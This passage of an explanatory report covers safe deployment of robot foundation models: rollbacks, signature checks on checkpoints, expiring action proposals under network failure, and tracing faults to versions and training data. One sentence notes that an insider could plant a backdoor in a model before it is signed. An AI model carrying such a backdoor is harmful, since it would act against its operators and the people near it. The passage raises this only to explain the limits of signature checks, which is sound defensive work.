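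If the trial goes badly, the supplier restores the previous checkpoint, which engineers call a rollback. Each robot should keep the old version and its settings on its own disk so that the rollback is quick. The supplier should also test the rollback in advance and make sure that no robot switches models while carrying something.

A rollback removes only the defects that came with the update. It won't fix a weakness the old checkpoint already had or a camera that has moved. Recordings from the bad release also remain in the supplier's data, so the supplier has to check them before training the next model on them.

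If a customer, such as a hotel, rents a model over the internet and the provider can change it without notice, the customer can't test a new version before using it or return to the old one. The customer should ask for a contract that lets it choose when to update and guarantees access to the previous version for some time.

### Is it the right checkpoint?

A digital signature can show that a checkpoint came from its supposed developer. The developer computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file, and signs it with a secret key. Before loading the model, the robot recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

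Checking a model file's signature before loading it costs very little and would stop a robot from loading an altered copy of a popular base model. A valid signature doesn't show that the original was safe, because a dishonest employee could plant a backdoor before the company signs the file. A customer who fine-tunes the model creates a new file, which needs its own signature and a record of its base model.

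Checking the weights file once doesn't protect the copy in memory. A robot could periodically recompute the hash of the loaded weights, which should reveal flipped bits, but error-correcting memory acts sooner.

### When the network fails

A robot whose model runs on a remote server still needs its own computer for safety. Ando's *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* suggests that the robot treat the model's output as a proposal rather than a command. Each proposal would list its limits on speed and force, what to do if a check fails, and when it expires, perhaps after 500 milliseconds. A separate program would check the proposal, and the robot would keep final authority to stop.

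The expiry time matters when the connection is slow. A movement computed for a tumbler could arrive after someone has picked the tumbler up, and the robot could hit the person's hand. If the movement has expired, the robot discards it and follows its local fallback.

Ando's design is a proposal without measurements. If each robot's only fallback were to stop, a broken link would still halt the whole fleet, as may have happened in Wuhan. With a small policy on board, each robot could at least put down what it is holding and move out of the corridor. DEM's low energy use suggests that such a policy could be practical on a robot's own computer, although Sun and colleagues measured that energy use on a workstation.

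### Tracing a fault to a shared version

When twenty hotels each report one broken tumbler, the supplier has to find out whether the breakages share a cause. Ando suggests labelling every proposed action with an identifier that links to the model version, the site and the log. For a fine-tuned model, the record should also include the base model's version, so that a developer can warn every customer whose model derives from that version.

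Suppose half the robots run version 12 and half run version 11, assigned at random, and ten robots in different hotels break a tumbler in the same week. If all ten run version 12, chance alone would produce this result only about once in 1,000 times. If they are split evenly, the cause is more likely to be something that affects both versions, such as the base model or a new type of glass. A staged release makes this comparison possible because some robots keep the old version.

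The version alone doesn't explain what happened. Jayaraj writes that a camera may show that a robot missed but not why the gripper lost the part. He recommends also recording the controller's state, the physical cause and the attempted recovery. Technicians on a production line often start by comparing the failed cycle with the last good one. They may find that a fixture has moved and that the policy is behaving exactly as before.

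If the policy is at fault, the developer can try to trace the problem to its training data. Agia describes CUPID, a method that uses influence functions to estimate how much each demonstration contributed to a policy's successes and failures. If a few mislabelled recordings are responsible, the developer can remove them and retrain the model. The new checkpoint serves all twenty tasks and has to pass the same gates as any other.
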